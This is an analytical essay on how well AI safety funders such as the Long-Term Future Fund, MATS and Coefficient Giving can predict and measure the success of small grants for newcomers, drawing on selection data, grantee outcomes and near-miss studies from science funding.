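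The forecasts are impressions from 23 conversations, and MATS Research calls them a synthesis rather than a quantitative study. When a commenter asked how well its 2024 report on the same subject had held up, the author replied that nobody had formally checked, but that the broad categories of researcher still seemed to make sense while employers' emphasis was shifting. A funder deciding on a six-month grant doesn't need to predict the job market in 2030, but it should ask what the applicant will be able to do in a year that a current AI system can't. An applicant who plans to reproduce a standard curriculum will have trouble answering, while one who plans to work through a real problem under experienced supervision will find it easier.

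## Whether funders can tell in advance who will do well

The three views differ largely on how well a funder can predict, before paying anyone, which newcomers will do well. The better a funder can judge newcomers from their applications, the less it gains from spreading small sums widely, testing people with a first grant, or waiting until they have proved themselves.

The correlation between a funder's scores and applicants' later performance is a rough measure of how well the funder can predict who will do well. It is 0 if the scores have no predictive value and 1 if they rank everyone perfectly. The table shows how many of the best 5 percent of applicants would get a grant if the funder chose the top-scoring fifth, assuming that scores and later performance both follow a bell curve.

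| Correlation between score and later performance | Share of the best 5% who get a grant |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 0.1 | 26% |
| 0.3 | 41% |
| 0.5 | 58% |
| 0.7 | 78% |

Even at 0.5, the funder turns away about four in ten of the people it most wants.

### One researcher's ratings of 60 newcomers

The closest evidence from AI safety comes from an anonymous senior researcher in the field. Around the start of 2023, the researcher listed people they had met before 2021 who were junior or new to the field when they met. The researcher tried to recall how promising each person had seemed at first, then rated how promising the person seemed in 2023, often after searching online for what the person had done since. Sixty of the people listed were junior and already wanted to work on AI safety when the researcher met them.

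The average rating rose by 0.05 on a ten-point scale, so the researcher's first ratings were neither too generous nor too harsh overall. But the individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.37, which is large when most ratings were between 5 and 8. The two people with the highest later ratings had first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average". The ratings of people who had made the best first impressions mostly stayed the same or fell a little, while those of people who had made poor ones tended to rise. Chance would produce this pattern, since a very high or low first rating is partly luck. The researcher concluded that they were pretty bad at spotting great people from a single meeting.

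How closely the first impressions matched the later ratings depends on how widely the ratings were spread, which the researcher didn't report. If both sets had a standard deviation of 1, changes of this size imply a correlation of about 0.06, which would make the first impressions almost useless. If the standard deviation was 1.5, the correlation is about 0.58. The narrow range of most ratings suggests the correlation was closer to 0.06 than to 0.58, but that is a guess.

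The method probably overstates how accurate the first impressions were. The researcher tried to recall those impressions years later, already knowing how people had turned out, and memory tends to drift towards what happened. The researcher also gave both ratings, so any reluctance to change their mind would make their judgement look more stable than it was.

A fund manager who has references and a piece of finished work knows more about an applicant than someone who has met them once, so managers may predict better than this researcher. But even longer acquaintance leaves some doubt. Beth Barnes, who by early 2023 was running the evaluations project at the Alignment Research Center, had twice had a manager choose not to keep working with her. When she became a manager, she found even long work trials hard to interpret. She mostly wanted to know how fast a candidate was improving, which is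 harder to see than what they can already do, and some candidates' results seemed to depend on how much attention she had given them.

### The comparison the LTFF could have made

No funder of small AI safety grants appears to have published the scores it gave applications alongside what recipients later did. Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, evaluated the fund's early grants one by one but kept the individual assessments private, apart from sharing them with some of the managers. The evaluation was meant to be quick, and many recipients had so little online that he couldn't tell whether they had produced nothing or just hadn't posted their work. In 2023 the managers said they were arranging retrospective evaluations with outside groups, including one of upskilling grants, but no results seem to have come out.

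The fund's managers raised the bar for grants in late 2022. Assuming their ratings were consistent, 28 percent of that year's grants would have fallen below the new bar. Anyone with the ratings could test how well they predict success by comparing how those recipients and the rest have done since. If the two groups did about equally well, the ratings predicted little near the bar, and raising it saved money without picking better people.

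But the sample would be small. At about 20 grants a month, the fund would have made roughly 200 grants in the ten months before the bar rose. If about half went to individuals for study or independent research, the comparison would be between groups of about 28 and 72 people. Suppose half of the higher-rated group and 30 percent of the lower-rated group were working in AI safety three years later. Even that gap would be barely distinguishable from luck. The comparison would provide almost no evidence about rare great successes, because the two groups together might include only two or three.

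The scores also measured whether a grant was worth its price, so a brilliant applicant who asked for too much money could be in the lower group. The comparison would have to assess applicants separately from the cost of their grants.

Funders also couldn't rely on a grant manager's later opinion of how a grant had gone. In 2022 Linch Zhang recommended $200,000 for three engineers to build Manifold Markets, a forecasting site. He felt shaky about the grant at first and "really good" about it later. By June 2023 he was more confused about its value, partly because funding had become scarcer and the $200,000 could have paid for something else.

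More objective measures have problems too. *Predicting Alignment Award Winners Using ChatGPT 4* found that AI safety papers get too few citations to give a strong signal of which newcomers had succeeded. Upvotes on the field's forums were easy to predict from the first few paragraphs of a post, and data on what jobs people got were hard to collect.

### What MATS learned from its applications

MATS isn't a funder, but it selects from a similar pool of people, and its mentors rate the fellows it admits. MATS (2026), an unsigned collection of 31 analyses of the programme's selection data, compares applications from several cohorts with those ratings.

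MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* covers three successive cohorts of 55 to 67 fellows each. It relates mentors' ratings to what was known about each fellow at application, such as education, coding score and, in the later two cohorts, reviewers' scores for research independence and past publications. Together these accounted for 8 percent of the variation in ratings in the first cohort, 34 percent in the second and 26 percent in the third.

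Those percentages are probably too high. With so few fellows and several features for each, even random numbers would appear to explain 5 to 9 percent of the variation in the first cohort and 11 to 17 percent in the other two. The usual correction for this brings the first cohort's correlation close to zero and leaves the other two at very roughly 0.35 and 0.5. No single feature was a strong predictor in all three cohorts.

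Applicants to MATS with high scores on CodeSignal, an online coding test, were much more likely to get in, but fellows' scores had about zero correlation with their mentors' ratings in each cohort. According to MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*, the test selected for something that didn't carry over into research engineering during the fellowship. MATS may have been paying attention to the wrong thing, but the correlation could also be low partly because people admitted for their scores, even in part, tend to have similar ones.

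None of these results include the applicants MATS turned down, because mentors never rated them. Many of them would presumably have done badly, so the applications probably predict performance better across the whole pool than among the people who got in.

References predicted performance less well than the LTFF's reliance on them would suggest. References from people at AI safety organisations improved applicants' chances of getting in more than any other kind, but they were only modestly related to mentors' later ratings, and most of that relationship disappeared after controlling for the rest of the application. The sample was small, and a manager who knows the referee personally may learn more from a reference than a yes-or-no entry in a dataset captures.

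Mentors' ratings are also a crude measure. They covered four qualities, including research execution and knowledge of AI safety, but a fellow rated highly on one usually scored highly on all four. The analysis treats this as a halo effect, in which a general impression influences every score. The average rating stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 across four cohorts, even though MATS changed how it chose fellows during that time. That could mean selection made little difference, or that mentors adjusted their expectations as the fellows changed.

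Later publications are a less subjective measure, and MATS's *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?* found a moderate link between them and applications. Given one fellow who went on to publish and one who didn't, a model using their applications would pick out the right one 72 to 78 percent of the time. MATS tested the model on the same people it had used to build it, between 21 and 87 in each cohort, so the model would do worse on new applicants. Reviewers' scores for past publications contributed the most to the predictions, but those scores don't help anyone choose among people who haven't published.

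MATS's analysts concluded that applications can show who is unlikely to succeed, but that ranking people within the top fifth is "largely guesswork". If the same is true of grant applications, funders can screen out weak applicants but can't reliably rank the strongest ones, and making many small grants is most attractive in that situation.

### Review scores and results in science

Far more data exist on grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's biggest funder of biomedical research. Its expert panels rank applications, and it funds them more or less in order until the money runs out. Economists at Harvard and Boston University compared the rankings of 137,215 grants, funded between 1980 and 2008, with the publications, citations and patents that followed. They looked only at funded grants, so the effect of the money itself couldn't explain the differences in results.

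Grants with better scores had better results. A score one standard deviation worse, or about 10 places out of 100, went with about 7 percent fewer publications, 15 percent fewer citations and 14 percent fewer patents. These figures compare applicants with similar publication records, experience, past grants and institutions, so the reviewers were seeing something that a CV didn't show.

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalyzed the same data, keeping only the 102,740 grants that had scored in the top 20 percent, since grants with worse scores rarely get funded today. Within this group, the score accounted for only about 1 percent of the variation in citations, a correlation of roughly 0.1. If the NIH had funded only the better-scoring half of these grants, a grant that turned out to be in the more-cited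 half would have had a 58 percent chance of being funded, compared with 50 percent if grants had been picked at random. Of the 1,987 grants with a score of zero, the best possible, 17 percent produced no citations.

Both results can be true because the scores predict average outcomes much better than the outcomes of individual grants. Grants in the full dataset led to an average of 291 citations, with a standard deviation of 574, so a 15 percent difference in the average is small compared with the variation between grants. A 15 percent gain is still useful to an agency that funds thousands of projects a year, but much less useful to a small fund choosing between two particular people.

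Reviewers also disagree with one another. Researchers studying Australian health and medical grants used differences in panel members' scores to estimate how often chance would change the decision. Out of 2,705 proposals, 9 percent would always have been funded, 61 percent never would, and the other 29 percent would have been funded only some of the time. Of the 620 that were funded, 59 percent would sometimes have been rejected. Here too, the panels were much more consistent about what to reject than what to fund.

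### Applicants without a record

The scientists in these studies had done research before, and many NIH applicants were renewing a grant they already held. That matters because reviewers may depend heavily on a person's record, and an unproven applicant's CV has little research on it. In one experiment, half of the panellists saw each applicant's CV and full proposal, and the other half saw the CV and a one-paragraph summary. Leaving out the full proposal had no detectable effect on the rankings.

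Studies of people with short records are less encouraging than the NIH results. *Admissions to MD-PhD programs* examined applicants for combined medical and research degrees in the United States, most of whom were presumably at the start of their careers. In a dataset from Penn and Einstein, nothing in the applications predicted who would leave the programme. Adding the admissions committee's overall score, which reflected interviews, didn't improve predictions of who would leave or how long the degree would take. Only 10 to 15 percent of students leave such programmes, so the committees may already have turned away most of the applicants who would have left.

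Effective altruism student groups have checked whether their admissions scores predict how people do, with mixed results. *Yale EA's Fellowship Application Scores were not Predictive* reports that after two years the organisers found no evidence that interview scores predicted how engaged people became, and that they later admitted everyone they interviewed. Another group found that its scores did predict performance, but only some of the criteria were predictive and there was little data. Neither group was choosing researchers, and engaging with a discussion fellowship is less demanding than doing six months of solo research.

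Letting AI models decide wouldn't solve the problem yet either. In tests on models released up to August 2026, nearly all leading models were no better than chance at predicting which AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer, while human experts were right 77 percent of the time. Even that 77 percent only measures agreement with other researchers, who could all be wrong about which project will succeed.

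Fang and colleagues suggested that reviewers could identify the top 20 percent of applications and then choose among them at random, and noted that New Zealand's Health Research Council already used a lottery for one of its grant schemes. A funder of small stipends could reject the weak applications, fund the few that stand out, and draw lots for the rest. This would take managers less time than deciding close calls, and people without contacts would have the same chance in the draw as everyone else. The applicants who lost the draw would also make a fair comparison group for measuring the grants' effect.

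A lottery wouldn't help everyone. If the anonymous senior researcher had screened applicants on first impressions, the newcomer who seemed "somewhat above average" might have made it into the draw, but the one who seemed "below average" would probably have been turned down before it.

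## What recipients went on to do

The first people the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) paid to study or do research alone have had about seven years to build careers, but hardly anyone has published a count of what they did. The main exception is Sempere's 2021 review of the grants the fund made in November 2018 and April 2019.

### Sempere's count

Sempere searched for each recipient on Google and on the two forums where people in the field post much of their informal work, and judged how the grant had gone. He consulted few people, partly to save money and partly to see how much an outsider could learn from public sources. All the recipients had at least two years to produce something. He rated 23 grants and left out five others, worth $195,000, because of a perceived conflict of interest.

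| Sempere's rating | Grants | Money | Mean grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 | $29,800 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 | $29,500 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 | $26,700 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 | $36,700 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 | $48,000 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 | $34,900 |

Sempere judged each grant by whether the recipient had done what the money was for, or something similarly valuable if the plan had changed. He published two assessments as examples. Robert Miles received $39,000 to make YouTube videos about AI alignment. His videos averaged about 20,000 views at the time of the grant, and the nine he made over the next two years averaged 107,000. Sempere rated this grant more successful than expected, although he couldn't tell whether the videos had led anyone to become a researcher or a donor.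 The other example was $50,000 for a community centre in Moscow. The organiser told him that the grant had kept the centre going until 2020 and that the centre had since moved its events online, so Sempere rated the grant as successful as expected.

In both cases, success meant roughly that the project went as planned or better. A funder making many small bets has to meet a much higher standard, because its successes must be valuable enough to make up for its failures.

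Of the 23 grants, 11 (48 percent) did at least as well as expected. Those 11 received $325,750, or about 41 percent of the money. That share is lower mainly because the six recipients about whom Sempere found very little had the largest grants on average. Without those six, 11 of 17 grants (65 percent) did at least as well as expected.

Sempere described the result as a success rate of 30 to 40 percent, which is lower than the rate by number of grants in his table. He didn't explain how he got that range, but it would fit if he had counted the five grants he left out as unsuccessful, because 11 of 28 grants is 39 percent and $325,750 of $998,650 is 33 percent. A donor who quotes "30 to 40 percent" may therefore be counting unevaluated grants as failures.

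The six unknown cases matter more than this discrepancy. Sempere first took a lack of online results as a sign of failure, but when he followed up on some of the grants, he found that a few recipients had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. The success rate by his standard is 48 percent if all six failed and 74 percent if all six succeeded. Even if the 17 grants he could judge were typical, the sample is so small that 11 successes would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 40 to 80 percent.

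Sempere was a little disappointed, but thought the rate might mean the fund was taking the right amount of risk. One reader of the review first reacted that so many grants had gone well that the fund couldn't be taking enough risk. Another pointed out that 99 percent of the good could have come from a single grant, in principle even one that Sempere had marked as a disappointment. This last objection matters most for hits-based giving, because the ratings compare each grant with expectations and don't measure how much good it did. A $10,000 grant that slightly exceeded a modest aim and a grant that launched an important organisation would both be rated "more successful than expected".

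### Who did well in 2018 and 2019

Recipients with past experience of the work they proposed seemed to Sempere to have done significantly better than the others. He thought this suggested a model in which people first pursue a direction for free, show that they can do it, and get paid later, though he noted that it has tradeoffs. A collaborator who had read the private version of the review also had the impression that people who had already produced something valuable went on to produce more, while those who hadn't did less well. The collaborator distinguished this kind of record from merely seeming prestigious.

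This is limited evidence for waiting until people have proved themselves. Neither of them published a breakdown, and with only 17 grants, a difference between experienced and inexperienced recipients may rest on three or four people. Sempere also judged success by what he could find online, and experienced people are more likely to have a website, a list of publications and readers who discuss their work.

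When another reader asked which kinds of grant had gone well, Sempere answered that individuals had done better than organisations, though there were few organisations to compare. He said most individuals pursuing research had visibly done well. The others seemed to have had less well-defined plans, but he warned that he might be calling their plans vague because they had failed. He couldn't check, because he had access only to the fund's published reasons for its grants, not to the applications.

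The review's most important limit, given in the same answer, is that only one of the grants was for upskilling. The review therefore gives a rough idea of how early independent-research grants went, but almost no information about what happens when a funder pays somebody to study.

The fund also changed a good deal after the two rounds that Sempere reviewed. It paid 327 grants in the sixteen months from January 2022, compared with 28 in those rounds, and readers of his review were already warning in 2021 that the fund was no longer the one he had studied. Sempere was surprised that neither the LTFF nor one of its large donors had done a similar review before him. He suggested that somebody could make such reviews routine by using the reports that recipients already sent to the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity behind EA Funds. In the discussion that followed, one person raised the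 idea of paying $2,000 for any outside evaluation that readers rated highly enough, whatever it concluded. Nobody seems to have published a second review like Sempere's.

Sempere kept most of his assessments private. He thought most recipients had taken risky bets in good faith, and that publicly judging them to have failed could hurt them or lead others to treat them badly. His judgements were also speculative, and a mistaken one could do the recipient a lot of harm. One 2019 recipient offered to have their own assessment published. A funder can avoid most of the problem by publishing totals without names, as Sempere did, but readers then have to trust that it counted fairly.

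### The evaluation the LTFF promised

After the LTFF published its report on 2022 and early 2023, a reader asked what share of upskilling recipients were doing useful work in the field several years later. The fund had no public data, but said it was conducting retrospective evaluations, particularly of upskilling grants, and hoped to have data to share within a few months. It was trying to use outside evaluators to reduce bias, though they would probably still come from the effective altruism community because such people knew the fund's measures and way of communicating.

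The fund said it had taken "some lightweight measures" internally and thought upskilling grants were "often pretty useful" for speeding people up and getting them to do valuable work. It also thought people often moved into such work soon after their grants. It didn't say what it had measured, how many people the measures covered, or what share of recipients it meant by "often".

The fund also counted useful work outside the area a person had studied as a success. That may be right, since someone who studies interpretability and ends up in AI policy hasn't failed. But it makes success easier to find, because almost any respectable job connected with large risks could qualify.

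The fund added that it had little long-term data because it had been making these grants for only one or two years. When the reader pointed out that the first one dated from early 2019, the fund clarified that it had been making large numbers of them for only a few years, and said it would flag the early ones to the people running the evaluation. One grantmaker wrote that they and others doing similar work would be extremely interested in the evaluation's results, and that the success rate would affect how likely they were to recommend a period of study or independent research.

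Three years later, no such evaluation appears to be public. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, Caleb Parikh explains why the fund is ending and what will happen to its money, but gives no figures on recipients. When EA Funds launched the successor, it called the LTFF "highly impactful" and said that many organisations and people had received their first funding from the LTFF, but did not say how many.

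In *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators*, Giving What We Can rated the LTFF a top fund and decided to give it half the budget of a new Giving What We Can fund for reducing catastrophic risks. It did so partly because it found that the LTFF had high-quality applicants. Applicant quality is a good reason to think a fund can spend money well, but it doesn't show what recipients did with their grants.

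### What other funders have published

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has the largest programme for individuals. Its *Support for career development and transitions* lists a total of $6,725,013 for 2022 to 2024, for people who wanted careers reducing global catastrophic risks, but doesn't give a success rate.

The funder does tell the stories of four past recipients on its *Career Development and Transition Funding* page, and all four went on to jobs or research in the field:

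- Alexandra Souly was a software engineer at Microsoft. Her grant paid for a master's degree in machine learning at University College London and a summer of preparation. She then interned at an academic AI safety centre in Berkeley, where she co-wrote a widely used test of how easily people can trick language models into giving harmful answers, and joined the British government's AI Security Institute.
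- Bryce Cai had co-founded a start-up that made biology software easier to use. He received three to six months' support to move into technical AI safety, and now works full-time at SecureBio, testing whether AI systems could help someone cause a biological disaster.
- Robi Rahman, a former chemical engineer, received funding for four months of part-time study and internships while finishing a master's degree. He worked at the research group Epoch AI from 2023 to 2025 and then moved to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's team on technical governance.
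- Cecil Abungu studied constitutional law. He received one grant in early 2020 to spend a year on AI governance at two research organisations, and a second in late 2021 for a doctorate at Cambridge.

The funder chose these cases, but the details are still useful. None of the four recipients spent the whole grant studying alone. Souly was at a university, Cai and Rahman had internships, and Abungu had two host organisations. Cai had planned to work through introductory interpretability projects but dropped them when SecureBio offered him an internship. An evaluator who compared his results with his original plan would have marked the grant a failure, so a fair evaluation has to include what recipients did instead.

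Four good careers aren't enough to judge how well the programme performs. If its grants averaged $40,000, which is only a guess, $6.7 million would have funded about 170 people, and these four would be about 2 percent of them. A funder could find four such successes whether 5 percent or 70 percent of its recipients had done well.

The closest thing to a broader assessment is Coefficient Giving's 2026 retrospective on its first open call for organisations that help people into high-impact careers. Coefficient Giving awarded $13.1 million to 28 of 474 applicants and estimated that each dollar would create about $5,500 of social benefit. But the money went to organisations rather than individuals, much of it for causes other than AI, and the $5,500 is a forecast that the team called early and uncertain. The team had also badly underestimated the number of applications, giving only a 25 percent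 chance to receiving more than 40, although predicting that number is a different task from estimating the value of a career.

The team found that applicants varied widely in how they tracked what happened to the people they helped, and it is considering a project to set clearer standards. If organisations that exist to change careers don't measure their results consistently, it is less surprising that a fund run by part-time managers didn't either.

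BlueDot Impact, which also runs courses, has made many career grants. Its *Grants* page lists 84 career-transition grants totalling $5.3 million, an average of about $63,000, and 1,359 "rapid grants" totalling $4.3 million, an average of about $3,200. In an earlier post, written after 77 rapid grants worth just over $50,000, BlueDot Impact said the programme had "worked" and that it was expanding it. It called some of the 77 its highest-impact bets, but gave no figures for what they had achieved.

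But BlueDot is better placed than the LTFF was to produce such figures. According to BlueDot Impact's *Career Transition Grants*, recipients send brief weekly updates, have regular check-ins, and write a short final report on what they produced, what they learned and what they will do next. They also have to return unspent money if they find a full-time job, so BlueDot will know about most people hired during a grant. With 84 recipients, it could estimate the share working in the field a year later to within about 11 percentage points. That isn't precise, but it would be more than any funder of these grants has published.

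Manifund's tally of its regranters' spending, described earlier, counts grants and dollars rather than results.

### The people paid to learn in 2019

Without an evaluation, the next best evidence comes from following a group of recipients chosen before anyone looks at how they did. One such group is the six named people whom the LTFF funded in its three 2019 rounds at least partly to learn technical skills or move into AI safety. Their grants totaled about $171,000. One person received the April grant for study before a doctorate. Three more appear in Long-Term Future Fund (2019), the fund's report on its third-quarter grants, and the other two in Habryka's report on the year-end grants.

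The fund published no follow-up on these recipients as a group, but the careers of three are easy to trace. Jess Whittlestone received $75,080 to research AI policy while learning machine learning, and went on to lead AI policy work at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Joar Skalse received $10,000 to learn machine learning so that he could do useful safety research sooner. He became first author of a 2022 paper that formally defined reward hacking, in which an AI system scores well by its stated measure without doing what its designers wanted. Vojtěch Kovařík received $43,000 to spend a year moving into the field, and later researched game theory and AI at Carnegie Mellon University.

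At least half of the group went on to visible work in the field. Nobody has published a follow-up on the other three, so we don't know how they did. If the fund counted only the three with visible work as successes, it would have spent about $57,000 per success. By the break-even arithmetic for many small bets, each of those three would have to be worth $57,000 more than their salary to justify funding the whole group. A single good year of research might be enough, provided it wouldn't have happened without the grant.

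But these three already had research experience, so they don't show what happens to unproven people. Whittlestone was already doing research on AI policy. Kovařík had done research in mathematics and game theory and had just finished an internship at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. A researcher there told the fund he had performed well. Skalse had co-written an influential paper on how a trained AI system might acquire goals its developers didn't intend. All three were new to some of the skills they needed, but their cases are consistent with Sempere's impression that experience helps.

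In its late-2019 rounds, the fund also gave five named people stipends of $20,000 to $40,000 each for independent research on AI safety or AI strategy. It later funded at least two of them again, John Wentworth and Tegan McCaslin. Wentworth had been posting his ideas on a forum for alignment researchers, several of whom gave him strong references. His 2019 grant was $30,000 to develop a mathematical theory of abstraction, and his 2022 stipend was six times as large. A repeat grant shows that the fund liked the work, but use of the work by an employer or another researcher would be stronger evidence of its value.

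This group's outcomes could also be used to test one of the fund's beliefs. Habryka wrote in the third-quarter report that success in mathematics olympiads was one of the best predictors available of someone's future progress on the core problems of AI safety. Enough time has passed to compare olympiad medallists with other recipients, but the numbers are small, and nobody appears to have tried.

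### The people paid to learn in 2022

The fund's 2022 list includes a larger group of about 21 named people whose one-line grant descriptions suggest they were funded mainly to study towards AI safety or explore a move into it. Their grants ranged from $745 to $96,000 and totaled roughly $600,000. As before, another reader might count a few more or fewer.

Published accounts record a next step for four of the 21. Jay Bailey, Jonathan Ng and Viktoria Malyasova went on to MATS, and Amrita Nair received a second grant. Malyasova already had her place at MATS when the fund paid her.

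Only Bailey's account shows the recipient getting a job, at the British government's AI safety task force, the forerunner of the AI Security Institute. It is available because he wrote it himself. One job among 21 people is a low minimum, not a 5 percent success rate, because most of the others have not written publicly about their careers. Finding out about the rest would mean writing to them, since public searches left Sempere unable to judge about a quarter of the grants he looked at.

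The people supporters of small grants mention most often were paid for independent research instead. Besides his $30,103 research grant, Marius Hobbhahn received $50,000 in May 2022 to pilot a way of helping promising people get into AI safety faster. In total, the fund gave him about $80,000 before Apollo Research existed.

The fund paid Joseph Bloom for his work on decision transformers. By the time it published its reasons for the grant a few months later, he had won further funding, and Anthropic had mentioned his work in an update on its own interpretability research. He later joined the AI Security Institute. Both men already had some research experience when they were funded, since Hobbhahn was working on a doctorate and Bloom had finished a first project.

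Apollo alone could justify everything the LTFF spent on independent-research stipends between January 2022 and April 2023, which was about $3.3 million. If Hobbhahn's grants deserved all the credit for Apollo, it would have to be worth $3.3 million more than the next-best use of the money to justify the total, assuming no other stipend achieved anything. If they deserved a tenth of the credit, it would have to be worth $33 million more. Someone who thinks highly of Apollo could accept even the $33 million figure, but someone who doubts that testing models for deception reduces the danger much could reasonably reject the lower one.

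The calculation can justify the fund's past spending, but it is a poor guide to the next grant because supporters cite Hobbhahn and Bloom for having succeeded and don't mention people who received similar stipends and left the field within a year. Apollo is also not evidence for upskilling grants, because Hobbhahn's $30,103 was for research.

### The recipients nobody can trace

Outsiders cannot follow every recipient from these years, because Bergal, Zhang and colleagues left 52 of them out of their report on request. Those 52 account for about 16 percent of the grants the fund paid in that period and 12 percent of the money. Their grants averaged about $27,000, compared with $37,000 for all grants, so they were probably more often individuals than organisations.

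Other recipients agreed to a published description without their name. Of the about 50 upskilling grants in the fund's list for January 2022 to April 2023, between 15 and 20 are anonymous. If upskilling grants were as common among the 52 unpublished grants as among the published ones, there would be about ten more upskilling grants. An outsider could then name only about half of the people the fund paid to study, and probably couldn't trace some of those because they have said nothing publicly about what they did next or have common surnames.

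It isn't clear which way requests for privacy skew the picture. Someone who expected to fail might have preferred privacy, but a fund manager sympathised with such requests because people very early in their careers don't know what they will do next and may not want a small grant to tie them publicly to effective altruism.

Some anonymous recipients already had good prospects when they received their grants. One received $14,488 to study AI safety before starting a fast-track job in the British civil service, and another received $15,000 to top up their income while working at a think tank. Because both are anonymous, outsiders can't tell whether they now advise ministers on AI. Government careers also produce fewer public records than research careers, so counting papers and forum posts would undervalue policy grants even if every recipient had agreed to be named.

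A list of visible successes leaves out many ordinary good outcomes, because founders of organisations and first authors of well-known papers have public profiles, while a competent engineer on a safety team may not. Failures are even harder to find, because people seldom announce that they have given up.

Only a funder can correct for both, because only a funder has the full list of names. A short survey of everyone the LTFF paid to study, published only as totals, would protect the privacy of those who asked for it. The LTFF has closed, but EA Funds is still operating and presumably has the records. Parikh, who advises EA Funds' new fund, would know which of the 2023 measures were worth repeating.

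## Whether recipients would have got there without the grant

Even a full count of what the LTFF's recipients went on to do would not show how much the grants contributed. Someone determined enough to leave a job and study AI safety on a reduced income might have got into the field without a grant, perhaps a year later. If a recipient took a job at a safety organisation, the employer might otherwise have hired someone just as good.

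### Counting only what the grants changed

If half the successes would have happened anyway, each of the others has to be worth twice as much for a funder to break even. Suppose 100 grants of $30,000 produce 10 good safety researchers, and 5 of them would have got there without help. The other 5 then have to be worth $600,000 each. If 2 of those 5 took jobs that equally good people would otherwise have done, the remaining 3 have to be worth $1 million each.

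The first 5 still count for something if the grants brought them in sooner. If each started a year earlier than they otherwise would have, and a year of a researcher's work is worth $100,000 more than it costs, their earlier starts are worth $500,000 in total. The 5 who depended on the grants then have to be worth $500,000 each instead of $600,000.

Displacement is also usually partial. The runner-up may be a little worse than the person hired, or may find another job in the field, so the field still gains someone. Such a gain is less likely with junior research jobs, for which thousands of fellowship graduates will be competing, than with an information security post that an employer has struggled to fill. Someone who founds an organisation, as Marius Hobbhahn did, creates jobs. An independent researcher doesn't take anyone's job but does use money that the funder would have given to the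 next applicant on its list.

The LTFF's managers considered applicants' alternatives when they could. Thomas Larsen weighed Joseph Bloom's chances of finding a job or another funder before recommending his grant. Caleb Parikh judged a $72,827 grant for a workshop in Japan to be about a quarter as cost-effective as it might have been, partly because Conjecture, the company running it, had other money. An organisation can get a grant for its most attractive project and spend the money this frees up on something the funder likes less. Similarly, an individual who accepts $1,000 for three months of study presumably has savings, and the grant may only let them keep more of those.

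### What the training programmes have measured

In 2026 an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety audited 17 of the field's talent programmes, including MATS, BlueDot Impact and AI Safety Camp. None had published a comparison group, whether rejected applicants, matched controls or people assigned at random. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their results, and only one gave a full cost per outcome. None had decided before a cohort began how it would measure success. Yet they all score applicants numerically, reject most of them and have their contact details, so they could compare the people they narrowly accepted with those they narrowly turned down.

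Without that comparison, even an impressive figure is hard to interpret. LASR Labs, a research programme, tells prospective applicants that 90 percent of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security. The training may be excellent, or the programme may be good at choosing people who were already heading into the field. An outside assessor commissioned by AI Safety Camp raised the same doubt about the camp's alumni, because the camp attracts people who are already interested in the field.

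In response to the audit, ML4Good, which also trains newcomers, published an impact assessment that it had previously used only in a funding application. It also said it would aim to include a comparison group for its next cohort.

MATS publishes more evidence on this question than most programmes. In a survey that 46 percent of its alumni answered, 30 percent said they would have taken part without any stipend. The true share could be anywhere from 14 percent, if none of the alumni who didn't answer would have come unpaid, to 68 percent, if all of them would have. The auditor thought that such keen people would probably have found another way into alignment research, so MATS might be measuring how well it selects people and reporting that as the effect of the programme. But alumni who would have come unpaid must also have valued the mentoring highly, and they might not have found it elsewhere.

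Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that the programme's main aim is to get people into AI safety careers as fast as possible. He said it deliberately picks the strongest applicants, who would presumably go straight into a job if they had a better offer. Among alumni who answered a survey, 78 percent said a publication would "possibly" or "probably" not have happened without MATS, and 24 percent said the programme had brought a publication forward by at least a month. The 78 percent combines two different answers, and both figures depend on alumni guessing what would have happened without the programme. MATS could measure its effect on speed more directly by comparing how long accepted and narrowly rejected applicants took to get their first job in the field.

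### Whether the same doubts apply to solo grants

A MATS fellow gets a mentor, colleagues and computing power as well as a stipend, while someone on a solo grant usually gets only the money. A recipient's willingness to work unpaid therefore counts more against a solo grant than against a MATS fellowship. If 30 percent of a funder's solo-grant recipients would have done the same study at the same pace without pay, the money made those people more comfortable and changed little else.

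Few people can study full-time unpaid, though, and many would realistically study in the evenings instead. Evening study would have taken Jay Bailey about a year instead of five months. If he would have kept going without the grant, it saved him about seven months, worth roughly $60,000 if a year of his work is worth $100,000 more than it costs. Savings like this could cover the average LTFF upskilling grant, about $22,000, if nearly four in ten recipients became good safety researchers, even if all of those researchers would eventually have got there without a grant.

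That estimate is too generous because it leaves out the people who would otherwise have got the newcomers' jobs. It is also too harsh because many evening students give up, and some of them would have entered the field if they had received a grant.

Solo applicants may have fewer alternatives than MATS fellows do, since some apply for grants after programmes have rejected them. But almost all the LTFF's grantees already belonged to communities where they would hear about other openings. Nobody has the data to say which matters more.

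A funder could ask applicants what they will do if it rejects them. Their answers mean little on their own, because applicants have a reason to say they will give up. But the funder could check a year later what the rejected applicants did.

### Narrow winners and narrow losers in science

Science funders have done something close to this. In a near-miss comparison, applicants who scored just above the funding cutoff are compared with those who scored just below it. The two groups are nearly alike, and small accidents of scoring determine who gets funded. If their careers then differ, the funding decision is the most likely reason.

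*The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) applies this design to a Dutch programme that gives recent PhDs grants of €250,000. The programme suits the design unusually well because every winner scored higher than every loser.

| Later outcome | Just above the line | Just below the line |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 59% | 40% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 26% | 10% |
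| Was a full professor 10 to 16 years later | 28% | 19% |

Within eight years the narrow winners had received about €180,000 more in later research funding than the narrow losers. But Bol and colleagues found that the winners hadn't published more or been cited more. The extra funding may have come because later panels were impressed by the earlier award, or because the winners had more time to write good proposals.

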